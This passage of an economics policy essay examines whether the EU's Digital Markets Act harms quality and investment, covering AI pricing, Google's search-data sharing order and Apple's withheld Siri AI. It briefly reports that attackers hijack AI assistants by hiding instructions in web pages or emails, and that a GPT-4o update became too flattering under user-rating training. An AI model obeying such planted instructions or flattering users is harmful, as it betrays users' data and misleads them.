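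The saving can affect quality, though. On a €10 monthly subscription, the developer kept €7 under the old terms and keeps €8 under the new ones if it uses Apple's payment system. An improvement that attracts 100 subscribers now earns the developer €800 a month instead of €700, so it has more reason to make it. Apple earns less from each subscription, so it has less reason to improve the App Store. Analysis Group compared prices, so its study cannot show whether apps became better.

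AI apps differ from most other apps because each request costs money to answer. If serving a subscriber costs €3 a month, the developer must charge €4.29 to cover that cost when it keeps 70% of the price, but only €3.75 when it keeps 80%. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the developer would respond to the lower commission by cutting its price by about 27 cents. Lower commissions should therefore reduce AI app prices somewhat more than game prices, but most of the saving would still go to the developer.

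### How fast AI prices fall

AI prices have fallen much faster than any regulator could have required. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a widely used knowledge test. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a 280-fold drop. In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and level of difficulty, with a median of 50. The fastest declines were recent, and the researchers warned that these might not last.

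Such numbers do not mean that providers are sacrificing quality to compete on price. The comparison holds capability constant, but most customers move to newer models that cost far more than last year's equivalent. Providers' costs have also fallen, because chips have improved and smaller models can now do what only large ones could. A provider's margin shrinks only if its price falls faster than its costs.

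Even when costs fall as fast as prices, the provider earns less on each token and has to sell more of them to earn the same total. If the price falls from €10 to €1 per million tokens and the cost from €5 to €0.50, the margin falls from €5 to €0.50, so the provider needs to sell ten times as many tokens. Whether use grows that much depends on how customers respond to the lower price.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, 2025) estimates how demand for AI models responds to price, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Its preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity is just above one, so a 10% price cut would increase use by slightly more than 10% and hardly change the provider's revenue.

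That figure includes both customers who switch between rivals and customers who use more AI when it becomes cheaper, while θp in the supply-chain model measures only switching. Since the total response is small, the part that comes from switching must be small too, at least in the short run. By the Dorfman–Steiner formula, providers have a good reason to spend on quality when customers respond weakly to price.

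Demirer and colleagues also found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured capability, yet many customers still pay for closed ones. These customers may value reliability, security or features that capability tests do not measure, in which case providers are competing on quality. Or they may not think the savings justify rewriting their software, in which case providers are benefiting from the kind of barrier the DMA is meant to remove.

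Companies probably respond more strongly to price over a longer period, because they need time to test another model and adapt their software to it. Rules that make switching easier would shorten that time, whether a company is moving to a better model or a cheaper one.

### Who pays for better models

If low prices were leaving model providers too little money for quality, their accounts should show it. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

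OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic thus spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI about $2.09. The comparison is rough, because companies decide what to leave out of an adjusted loss. But it suggests that customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's spending, including its work on new models, and for about half of OpenAI's.

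Investors and lenders cover the rest because they expect later profits. They also back future spending commitments that current revenue could not support. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of these commitments in its filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing or keeps raising money.

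A rule that reduces margins several years from now could therefore affect spending today, even if no price has changed. Suppose a provider can train a model for $1 billion and expects it to earn $300 million a year for five years, after the cost of serving customers. Investors who want a return of 15% a year would value those earnings at about $1,006 million, so the model is just worth training. If they expect a rule to cut EU earnings by a fifth from the third year on, and the EU provides a quarter of the total, the value falls to about $980 million. That is less than the cost of training, so the provider would not train the model.

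In this example, the expected rule reduces the value of the project by less than 3%, so it would stop only projects that were barely worth doing. Uncertainty about growth, competitors and chip prices must move investors' estimates by much more. The effect would be larger if investors feared that the rule would give rivals access to the model itself.

Expected regulation can also make it easier for a company to raise money. Scott Morton argues that a start-up that expects equal access to Android phones can promise its investors a larger market. The same announcement from Brussels may therefore lower one AI company's financing costs and raise another's. Either could happen to Anthropic and OpenAI, since both depend on gatekeepers' platforms and might one day be designated as gatekeepers themselves.

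### China's price war

Chinese AI companies have already tried very low prices. In May 2024 DeepSeek launched a model at about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million input tokens. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, then priced its main model at 0.8 yuan and advertised it as 99.3% cheaper than the industry norm. Reuters reported later that month that Alibaba had cut prices by up to 97% and that, within hours, Baidu had made two models free.

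The largest Chinese companies increased their investment despite low prices, which suggests that low prices do not lead directly to low investment. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models of the time at a fraction of their price.

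Some smaller companies did scale back. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training its own very large models in early 2025 and began building products for businesses. It had raised a lot of money but had no other business to pay for training while model prices were close to cost.

The companies that kept investing had other sources of money. Alibaba has online shops and a cloud business, ByteDance has advertising, and a hedge fund backed DeepSeek. DeepSeek had also found cheaper ways to run its models, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that its prices still left a small profit. For Alibaba, a cheap model can pay for itself by bringing customers to its cloud, just as a good App Store helps Apple sell phones.

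None of this proves that the price war caused the investment or the retreat. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 alarmed its competitors and drew money into Chinese AI, and American export controls limited how many advanced chips Chinese companies could buy. It is also unknown how much better the models would have been if prices had stayed high. But the pattern fits Schumpeter's argument that profits pay for risky projects, except that here the profits came from neighbouring businesses. A price war like this favours large platforms over independent model providers, which is the opposite of what the DMA is supposed to do.

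## Whether duties to share networks and data weaken investment

Like falling prices, a duty to share threatens the return on an investment. Teece and Kahwaty warned that rivals can then profit from the investment without bearing its cost, which economists call free-riding. The damage depends mainly on how much the rivals have to pay.

Suppose a company can build a dataset for €100 million and would earn €150 million from it if nobody else could use it. If a rule requires the company to share the dataset, €70 million of those earnings move to rivals. The company keeps €80 million, which does not cover the cost, so it will build the dataset only if rivals pay at least €20 million for access.

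| Total access fees (€ million) | Owner's profit if it builds | Rivals' gain if it builds | Does the owner build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 70 | No |
| 20 | 0 | 50 | Only just |
| 45 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| 70 | 50 | 0 | Yes |

With free access, there is no dataset to share, so nobody benefits. Any fee between €20 million and €70 million covers the owner's cost and still leaves rivals with a gain, but a regulator seldom knows either figure.

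A low fee for access to an existing dataset reduces the owner's incentive to build the next one. A regulator can miss this effect when it cuts the fee, because the owner has already spent the €100 million and will go on using the data whatever rivals pay. Rivals may also have less reason to build a dataset of their own, the same risk that Blockx sees in access to Android and iOS. However, the example assumes that sharing only moves earnings from one company to another. If rivals use the data to make something the owner would never have made, total earnings grow and rivals can afford a higher fee.

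### The record of telephone networks

Telecoms regulators have the longest experience with this problem. When European countries opened their telephone markets to competition in the 1990s, the former state monopolies owned the copper wires to nearly every home, and newcomers could not afford to lay a second set. From 2001 an EU regulation made the former monopolies rent these wires to competitors, which is called local loop unbundling. A newcomer installs its own equipment in the local telephone exchange, connects it to the rented wires and sells its own broadband.

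Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 countries over ten years. They compared the strictness of each country's access rules with the operators' stock of physical assets, and allowed for the possibility that regulators also react to investment. Stricter rules reduced investment by incumbents and by individual newcomers, although newcomers as a group invested more.

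Grajek and Röller also found that regulators imposed more access duties where incumbents had invested more. Regulators face the same temptation here as in the dataset example, because a good network is worth sharing. An incumbent that expects a sharing duty if it builds one will invest less even before a regulator acts.

Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015) reached a more favourable result in *Unbundling the Incumbent*. They used detailed local data from across the UK to study the effects of newcomers renting the wires of BT, the former monopoly. This unbundling increased the number of broadband customers only in the early years, before the market matured. Its effect on speed lasted, because newcomers offered faster connections than BT. Competition from cable, whose owner did not have to share its network, raised both the number of customers and the speed.

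The two studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. An incumbent can spend less while customers get faster broadband, if newcomers attach better equipment to the same wires. The British comparison between areas would also miss the harm if the rule led BT to postpone an upgrade of its national network, because every area would lose equally. Grajek and Röller's comparison between countries could detect such a loss, but it measures what companies spent and cannot show how much customers gained from it.

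The age of the network matters too. BT had inherited much of its copper from the state, so cheap access to it could not undo the original investment, but cheap access to new fibre lines could discourage BT from building them. In 2010 the UK regulator, Ofcom, required BT to let rivals use its new fibre network but left BT free to set the price. Ofcom capped the price of one of the main fibre products only in 2018, so BT had eight years to earn a return before the cap.

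Regulators hoped that newcomers would first rent access to existing networks and later build their own. In 2006 Martin Cave called this a "ladder of investment" and proposed that regulators push newcomers up it, for instance by raising the rent over time. Marc Bourreau, Pınar Doğan and Matthieu Manant objected in 2010 that a newcomer with a good income from renting has less to gain from building. This is Arrow's replacement effect again, except that here it discourages the newcomer from investing.

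### What Google has to share

The DMA's closest equivalent to unbundling is its duty to share search data. Google already offered some data from March 2024, but only one company took out a licence, and it bought only a small sample. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. According to PPC Land, 80% to 90% of queries in such a period come from a single user, so this rule removed at least nine in ten unique queries. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived, and a full file for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue.

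The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 replaces that offer. To be eligible, a company must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search engine there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. The Commission also made AI chatbots that search the web eligible. Alphabet had argued that these were virtual assistants, but the Commission replied that their search component works like any other search engine. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by countries that pose serious security risks.

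Successful applicants will see what people typed, which results Google displayed and in what position, what users clicked, and how long they looked at each result. The data will include searches in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers. Searches made through Gemini are left for later talks between Google and the Commission. Google must deliver the data in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches.

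Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. They may not train general-purpose AI models on it, build advertising profiles or systematically reproduce Google's results. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that the seven-day delay and the five-year limit on each company's access should encourage recipients to develop their own technology. Cave's ladder relied on a similar idea.

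To hide who made each search, Google has to strip out account names, device identifiers and exact times. It then checks every name, number and word in a query separately, and keeps the query only if each appeared in the searches of more than 50 signed-in users. Google can therefore keep a query such as "bus from Dundrum to Red Cow" even if only one person typed it, because many people have used each of the words. This check removes 10% to 20% of unique queries. Google also drops unusually long queries, and places each remaining user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same language, location and type of device. It may link no more than three consecutive searches by the same person.

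Google says these measures do not protect users' privacy, which is part of a search engine's quality. In April it told Politico that its security team had linked queries in the Commission's draft dataset to named people in less than two hours. The Commission replied that Google had spent at least two months on its tests, with 10 to 15 engineers and none of the safeguards that recipients must have, and had found only carefully chosen extreme cases. The Commission then raised the size of the groups to 1,000. Its experts reviewed the five most sensitive of 30,000 sets of searches that might each have come from one person, and none of the sets that did come from one person led directly to a name. This is somewhat reassuring, but five is a small sample, and the experts' report also gave one success rate as 20% when it should have been about 50%.

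### Whether the price protects investment

The price formula lets Google recover the cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital it uses for this, but not the cost of collecting the data. In the dataset example, if sharing cost €5 million, the fees would come to only a little more than that, far below the €20 million the owner needs, so the owner would not have created the dataset under such a rule.

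Search data differs from that dataset because Google collects it in the ordinary course of running a profitable search engine. Google would record clicks even if it had to give the records away. The Commission also allows a higher price if Google can show that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it, as in the example. But this exception would do little to rescue such an investment, because the extra margin cannot exceed the percentage margin that Google Search earns. If that were 40% of the price, Google could charge about €8 million for sharing that costs €5 million, which would still not close a gap of €20 million.

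Google may also charge the extra margin to recipients that pass the DMA's size test for gatekeepers. Microsoft passes it, and OpenAI probably does too. The charge is a reasonable response to free-riding, because the largest rivals could take the most business from Google and can best afford to pay.

Alphabet wanted a price based on what the data is worth to buyers. Its own estimates of that value varied enormously, with the highest between $20 billion and $25 billion. Rivals replied that the data is valuable partly because no one else has it, so a price based on its value would reward Google for its dominance. They have a point, but Alphabet is right that a price based on cost doesn't reward a company for making the data valuable.

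The Commission slightly overstates its case when it argues that Google will "retain all incentives to innovate" because it does not have to share its algorithms. The shared records show which results Google chose for each query, so a rival can learn from an improvement in Google's ranking soon after Google makes it.

A 2011 test showed that a rival can pick up some of Google's work from clicks. Google's engineers set up about 100 fake results for nonsense queries and ran those searches with Microsoft's browser tools switched on. Search Engine Land reported that between seven and nine of the fakes later appeared in Microsoft's Bing, so more than nine in ten did not. Microsoft said that clicks were only one of more than 1,000 signals it used.

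Google would probably lose little, because the duty to share data applies only in the EU. If a quarter of Google's customers live there, and rivals used the shared data to win back a quarter of the EU customers that an improvement attracts, Google would lose about 6% of the return on the improvement.

Under an EU order, Google must start sharing data in January 2027. *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Google challenged the order in court on 29 September 2026. *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the order until it rules.

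### The American remedies

An American court ordered something similar in the Google search monopoly case that Scott Morton cites. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google in 2024, decided on remedies in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he declined to break up the company. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, he thought making Google sell Chrome or Android would go beyond the conduct he had found illegal, which mostly concerned distribution agreements.

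Mehta instead ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to syndicate its results, meaning that it must supply them for rivals to show their own users. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* says a technical committee will work out the details, including privacy protections. For six years, Google also may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.

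The American order thus gives rivals finished search results as well as data. Syndicated results would let a small search engine offer good answers immediately, but it could then put off building its own index of the web, as critics of the ladder would predict. The EU's order helps newcomers more slowly but gives them more reason to build their own index. The orders differ less on the price of data, which the American court set at marginal cost, while the EU adds a limited return.

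Google appealed in January 2026. It asked Mehta to postpone the data sharing until the appeal was over (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). He refused in May because the sharing was still months away. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes him saying that "neither the court nor the parties have any concrete point of reference" for the harm that sharing might do. Google can ask again once a competitor is set to receive access (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026).

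The government has also appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that it wants to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes a dispute over how to carry out the order, in which Google accuses enforcers of demanding more than Mehta intended. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Evidence on how sharing search data affects investment will therefore not be available until at least 2027.

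### Whether data or habit keeps Google ahead

Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, argue that a sharing duty can increase investment. In their model, two companies repeatedly decide how much to spend on quality, and data about users makes improvements cheaper. The company with more users has more data, so it improves its product at lower cost and attracts still more users. They show that, under very mild conditions, the market then tips, meaning that it moves towards a monopoly.

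Suppose an improvement would bring a search engine €50 million of new business. It would cost €20 million for an engine with 90% of users and €80 million for one with 10%, which has much less data to learn from. The small engine doesn't invest, and the large one then has little reason to improve because its users have nowhere better to go. If the two pool their data, the improvement costs each about €20 million, and each has to make it or lose users to the other.

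Sharing raises investment in this model because data is a by-product of having users, so a company does not have to decide to pay for it. Sharing lowers investment in the dataset example because the dataset is a separate project that has to earn back its cost. Search logs are mostly a by-product, so Prüfer and Schottmüller's model fits them better, provided that the data makes a large difference to quality.

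According to Mehta's 2024 judgment, Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years. But Bing may not need that much data. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2017) studied search engines that had responded to pressure from regulators by keeping their logs for less time, and found little evidence that the results became less accurate.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with American desktop users to find out why people stay with Google. Making Google users choose actively between search engines raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. Other users accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% of them then preferred to keep it because it was better than they had expected. When the researchers changed the default to Bing, many users never changed it back.

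Allcott and colleagues estimated that correcting people's beliefs and removing the other obstacles would raise Bing's market share by 15 percentage points. Using Microsoft's records, they also predicted that access to Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly and have little effect on its market share. If so, Bing's main problem is that people don't know how good it is, which more click data would not fix.

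This is strong evidence about Bing, but Bing is the largest rival and already sees a great many queries. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2022), by Tobias Klein, Madina Kurmangaliyeva, Jens Prüfer and Patricia Prüfer, studied a small search engine whose results were about as good as Google's for popular queries but worse for rare ones. The study then kept the engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of data it could use, which confirmed that a shortage of data was holding it back. Jens Prüfer also helped to write the theory this study supports, but an experiment that changes only the data is a good test of the theory's main assumption.

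Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi (2023) found in Yahoo's search records that additional data on a query improved results faster when the search engine also knew more about the people searching. The EU's dataset leaves out most of this information about searchers because it contains no search histories and links at most three searches. Recipients will therefore learn less from each query than Google does, even though they will see most of the rare queries that Google's old offer removed.

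The Commission's order therefore seems most likely to help small search engines and chatbots answer rare queries. It will probably do little to reduce Google's share of about 90%, because Allcott and colleagues' results suggest most users would not notice that the alternatives had improved. Choice screens would not be enough either, judging by the 1.1-point gain. Having people use an alternative for a while changed more minds, but neither the EU's order nor the American one requires that.

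### Whether clicks matter for AI models

A chatbot that searches the web uses a language model to write the answer and a search component to find current pages. Click data helps the search component because, like a search engine, it has to choose the right pages for a question. The Commission believes that Google's chatbots already find web content better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe because Google can use its search records. Prüfer and Schottmüller describe such a case, in which a company that dominates one market uses its data to take over a connected one.

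OpenAI and Anthropic, however, built leading language models without owning a large search engine, so the model itself evidently needs click data much less. Clicks help a search engine identify useful pages but contain little information about how to prove a theorem or fix a program, so the Commission's ban on training general-purpose models with the data probably does recipients little harm.

Chatbots and other AI products also produce data similar to clicks when a user accepts a suggestion, corrects an answer or gives up. Cursor reported in 2025 that it had trained its code-completion model on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. If this kind of learning becomes important, a provider with more users could improve its products more cheaply, and the market could tip as search did.

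User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People who ask for medical or legal advice often cannot judge whether the answer was right, unlike people who search for a train timetable and can see whether they found it.

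AI companies therefore pay for much of their training data. They hire experts to write and grade answers and build large collections of tasks that a computer can check, such as programs with tests. A small company with enough money can do the same, which makes tipping less likely than in search, where a newcomer cannot buy the rare queries that only Google sees. But paying to create data brings AI closer to the dataset example. A provider that had to share such data for the cost of sending it would have good reason to make less of it, so a regulator could not safely apply the price formula for search logs to training data that companies paid to create.

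## Whether withheld features are a cost of the law or a choice of the company

A company that has to share a product with rivals can decide not to offer it. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said the same day that people in the EU would not get it on their iPhones and iPads. Apple blamed the DMA, and the Commission blamed Apple. Critics of the law can count the missing assistant as a loss of quality, but how much of that loss the law caused depends on why Apple held the assistant back.

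### The dispute over Siri AI

According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), EU users don't get Siri AI, which can find personal information on a phone and carry out tasks that take several steps. They also don't get an app for returning to earlier conversations, new writing tools or a Siri mode in the camera. They can't use Siri AI on the Apple Watch either, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it.

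Apple objects on security grounds. It says that as soon as it launches Siri AI in the EU, the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any other assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps. Such an assistant could read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user watching. Apple adds that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Attackers typically do this by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the assistant reads.

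Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports another argument that Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, made in an interview with the French site Numerama. Siri AI indexes a user's communications so that it can answer questions about them, and Apple suggested that advertisers would use their own assistants to mine that index.

Apple says it offered the Commission software called Trusted System Agent, which would stand between other assistants and the phone. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's proposal would have limited the data these assistants could reach. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the software over 18 months. The Commission refused.

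Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He compared the request to asking a police officer for permission to ignore the speed limit. MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) quotes him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop a way of opening the iPhone that met EU privacy and security standards.

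These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Apple's "gradual" plan and the Commission's "exemption" appear to refer to the same 18 months, in which Siri AI would have been on EU phones while rivals waited for comparable access. Regnier is right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI, but it does attach a condition to the launch, which Apple refused. Apple and the Commission disagree over whether Apple may make rivals wait, and whether access through Apple's intermediary would be as good as Siri AI's own.

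The two sides have kept talking. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, spoke to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither side said what they had agreed. In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) pointed out that a Commission Q&A page gave a rather different account of the delay from Apple's.

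Apple released Siri AI elsewhere on 14 September. On 8 December Cook's successor, John Ternus, said Apple was working to make it available to everyone in a way that protects privacy and security. EU users still had Siri AI only on Macs at that point, according to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026).

### What the Mac shows

Apple announced Siri AI for EU users of macOS and visionOS, which run on its Macs and Vision Pro headset. The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA, but not macOS or visionOS. The EU's privacy law and AI Act apply equally to Macs and iPhones, so neither can explain why Apple treats the two devices differently. Without the DMA, Apple would almost certainly have launched Siri AI on EU iPhones.

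The comparison also weakens Apple's security argument. As Pixel Envy notes, macOS is a fairly open system where people already run other companies' AI apps, and Apple considers Siri AI safe enough to launch there. Apple could answer that a phone is a more tempting target because people carry it everywhere and often receive their bank's security codes on it. That is a fair reason to require stronger safeguards on the phone, but not to assume that only Apple's assistant could meet them.

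MacRumors reported in *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) that Siri AI was also missing from China at launch. Apple therefore holds products back in large markets when local conditions make a launch difficult, and its conduct in the EU is less unusual than it looks.

How much EU users have lost so far depends partly on their language. Siri AI worked only in English until 26 October, when Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. German was still missing (Nicolas 2026, *Siri AI*). Even without the DMA, a Spanish speaker in Madrid would have had to wait until late October, and a German speaker in Berlin who wants an assistant in German has not lost anything yet. The loss will grow as Apple adds languages.

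### Cost, caution or bargaining

The Mac comparison identifies the DMA as the trigger, but it cannot show which of Apple's possible motives was decisive.

Apple may need time to open Siri AI's index, which it designed for one assistant, to others. That work includes building permissions, writing documentation and testing how outside software behaves. The Mac needs less of it because Apple has no duty to open Siri AI's functions there. Apple may also be cautious because the Commission fined it €500 million in April 2025 over its App Store rules, and launching before settling a dispute with the regulator risks another fine.

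The third possibility is that Apple is using the delay to bargain with the EU. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) treats Apple's unusually sharp press release as more remarkable than the delay itself, and reports that critics saw it as a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU. Apple had asked for the DMA's repeal a year earlier, and anger among iPhone owners would help its case.

Withholding a feature also costs Apple revenue. The Standard's *EU says it held constructive talks with Apple CEO Cook* puts Europe at nearly 27% of Apple's sales, although Apple does not publish a figure for the EU alone. But a company can rationally accept a temporary loss to get better terms. Suppose Siri AI would earn Apple €100 million a year in the EU if no rival had the same access, but complying with the DMA costs €20 million a year and rivals with equal access take another €40 million. Apple would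 still earn €40 million a year, or €120 million over three years, so launching is better than never launching.

Now suppose Apple believes that withholding Siri AI for a year would persuade the Commission to soften its demands, so that rivals take only €10 million a year. Apple would earn nothing in the first year and €70 million in each of the next two, for a total of €140 million. It would therefore earn more by waiting, even though complying would also be profitable. If Apple is unsure whether the Commission will give way, waiting is more profitable only if it thinks the chance is above two in three.

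An outsider would see a missing feature and a company that blames the law both in this example and in one where compliance cost more than Siri AI could earn, but the two cases call for different responses. If engineering is the obstacle, more time or a narrower duty would bring the feature to users sooner. If Apple is bargaining, a concession would also bring the feature sooner, but it would make every gatekeeper more inclined to withhold the next one.

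Apple's internal documents would be the best evidence, especially those from before the public quarrel. Engineers' estimates of the work would show whether 18 months was realistic, and executives' messages might show whether they discussed the delay as a source of pressure. The Commission can demand these documents. Pixel Envy relays a June report that none of Apple's engineers were then working on opening Siri AI to competitors. This suggests that the delay was not only due to the time the work takes, although Apple had little reason to keep building a solution that the Commission had just rejected.

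It would also help to know how long Apple takes to launch a withheld feature once it knows exactly what the law requires. If the Commission issued a specification decision for assistants on the iPhone and Apple launched the feature a few weeks later, engineering could hardly have been the main obstacle, though uncertainty about the law might still have been.

### Earlier delays

Companies that are not gatekeepers also launch some products late in the EU, so their launches provide another check. The table gives approximate delays for some well-known cases.

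| Product | Company | First release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | Meta | July 2023 | December 2023 | 5 months |
| Advanced voice mode in ChatGPT | OpenAI | September 2024 | October 2024 | 1 month |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Apple | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Sora, a video generator | OpenAI | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months |
| Live translation with AirPods | Apple | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |

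OpenAI had no duties under the DMA, yet its EU users waited one month for the voice mode and three for Sora. Privacy law and general caution evidently delay some launches even where the DMA does not apply. These few prominent cases are not enough to estimate reliably how much extra delay the DMA causes, but they do show that critics should not attribute all of a gatekeeper's delay to it.

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for writing, summaries and images, is the closest precedent for Siri AI, and *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) treats the two delays as one story. In June 2024 Apple said the DMA would keep Apple Intelligence off EU iPhones that year. EU users could run it on a Mac from October if they set the computer to American English. That month Apple also said the features would reach EU iPhones the following April. They arrived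 on 31 March 2025, together with the first French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, so most people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain got Apple Intelligence in their own language as soon as anyone did.

When a company sets a release date for a delayed feature and meets it, the delay looks more like engineering or legal preparation than bargaining. Live translation, in which AirPods interpret a conversation for the wearer, fits this pattern. Apple had said it needed more time to open the function to other companies' headphones, and it delivered within three months.

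Siri AI has no release date in the EU. Neither did iPhone mirroring, which lets people operate their phone from a Mac. Apple released it elsewhere in September 2024, and it had still not reached the EU more than a year later. The Standard also lists location features in Apple Maps among those that Apple says it postponed because of the DMA. A five-month delay is a small loss of quality over the life of a phone, but never getting a feature is a larger one. The two longest absences involve functions that need deep access to the phone and would be the most useful to rivals.

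### Equal treatment by removal

Apple says its duty to give other assistants the same access as Siri AI begins only when it launches Siri AI in the EU. On that account, its refusal to launch also prevents rivals from offering the feature to iPhone users there.

Google responded to a different duty in a similar way. Before the DMA took effect, people who looked up a place in Google Search could click the map in the results to open Google Maps. The ban on self-preferencing meant Google could no longer send searchers only to its own map service, so in early 2024 it removed the link for EU users. It could presumably have offered a choice of map services instead, which would have kept the shortcut and let rivals compete for those users.

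Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi used the change as a natural experiment, comparing EU countries with countries where the link remained. Europeans searched for Google Maps by name more often, while rival map services gained little. People kept using the product they were used to but took an extra step to reach it. Critics of the DMA can fairly cite this as a case where a duty made a service slightly worse and increased competition almost not at all.

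But the study tests the removal of a link, not the addition of links to rivals. Firefox gained users in the EU after phones displayed it as an option, whereas nobody displayed other map services in place of Google's link. The result is therefore better evidence about letting a gatekeeper comply by removing a link than about the ban on self-preferencing. A regulator that wants to protect quality would have to examine how a company complies and push for solutions that add options.

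### What Google has to open on Android

The Commission took that approach with AI assistants on Android phones. Google could not easily withdraw Gemini, because it was already on phones across the EU. In the decision of 16 July 2026 that Scott Morton defends, the Commission ordered Google to open 11 features. The order also covers other manufacturers' phones, and an assistant does not have to be the phone's default to benefit.

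The European Commission allows Google to require certification for five of the features.

| Purpose | What other assistants can use | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | The home button | No |
| | A wake word of their own, even when the screen is off | No |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | The user's current context, to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
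| | Live input from microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Acting for the user | Tasks inside other apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| | Operating an app in a hidden window, as a person would | Yes |
| | Phone settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Computing | Google's AI models on the phone | No |
| | Their own AI models on the phone | No |
| | Running in the background | No |

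Users still decide which features each assistant may use. Whenever Google adds a function to one of these features for its own assistant, it must give other companies the function at the same time, so it cannot comply once and then keep later improvements to itself. This requirement is also the part of the decision most likely to slow Google down.

Google has to open the features in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year for the function that lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Gemini can keep its advantages until then, which for most features is a little over a year. Apple had asked for 18 months, which would have given Siri AI a similar head start. The Commission would say that Google is under a binding order with fixed dates and regular progress reports, while Apple offered only a plan of its own. The difference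 is real but means little to users. A gatekeeper can keep its product on the market while it complies if it launched before the rules became specific, but otherwise it has to comply before launching.

### How the decision changed

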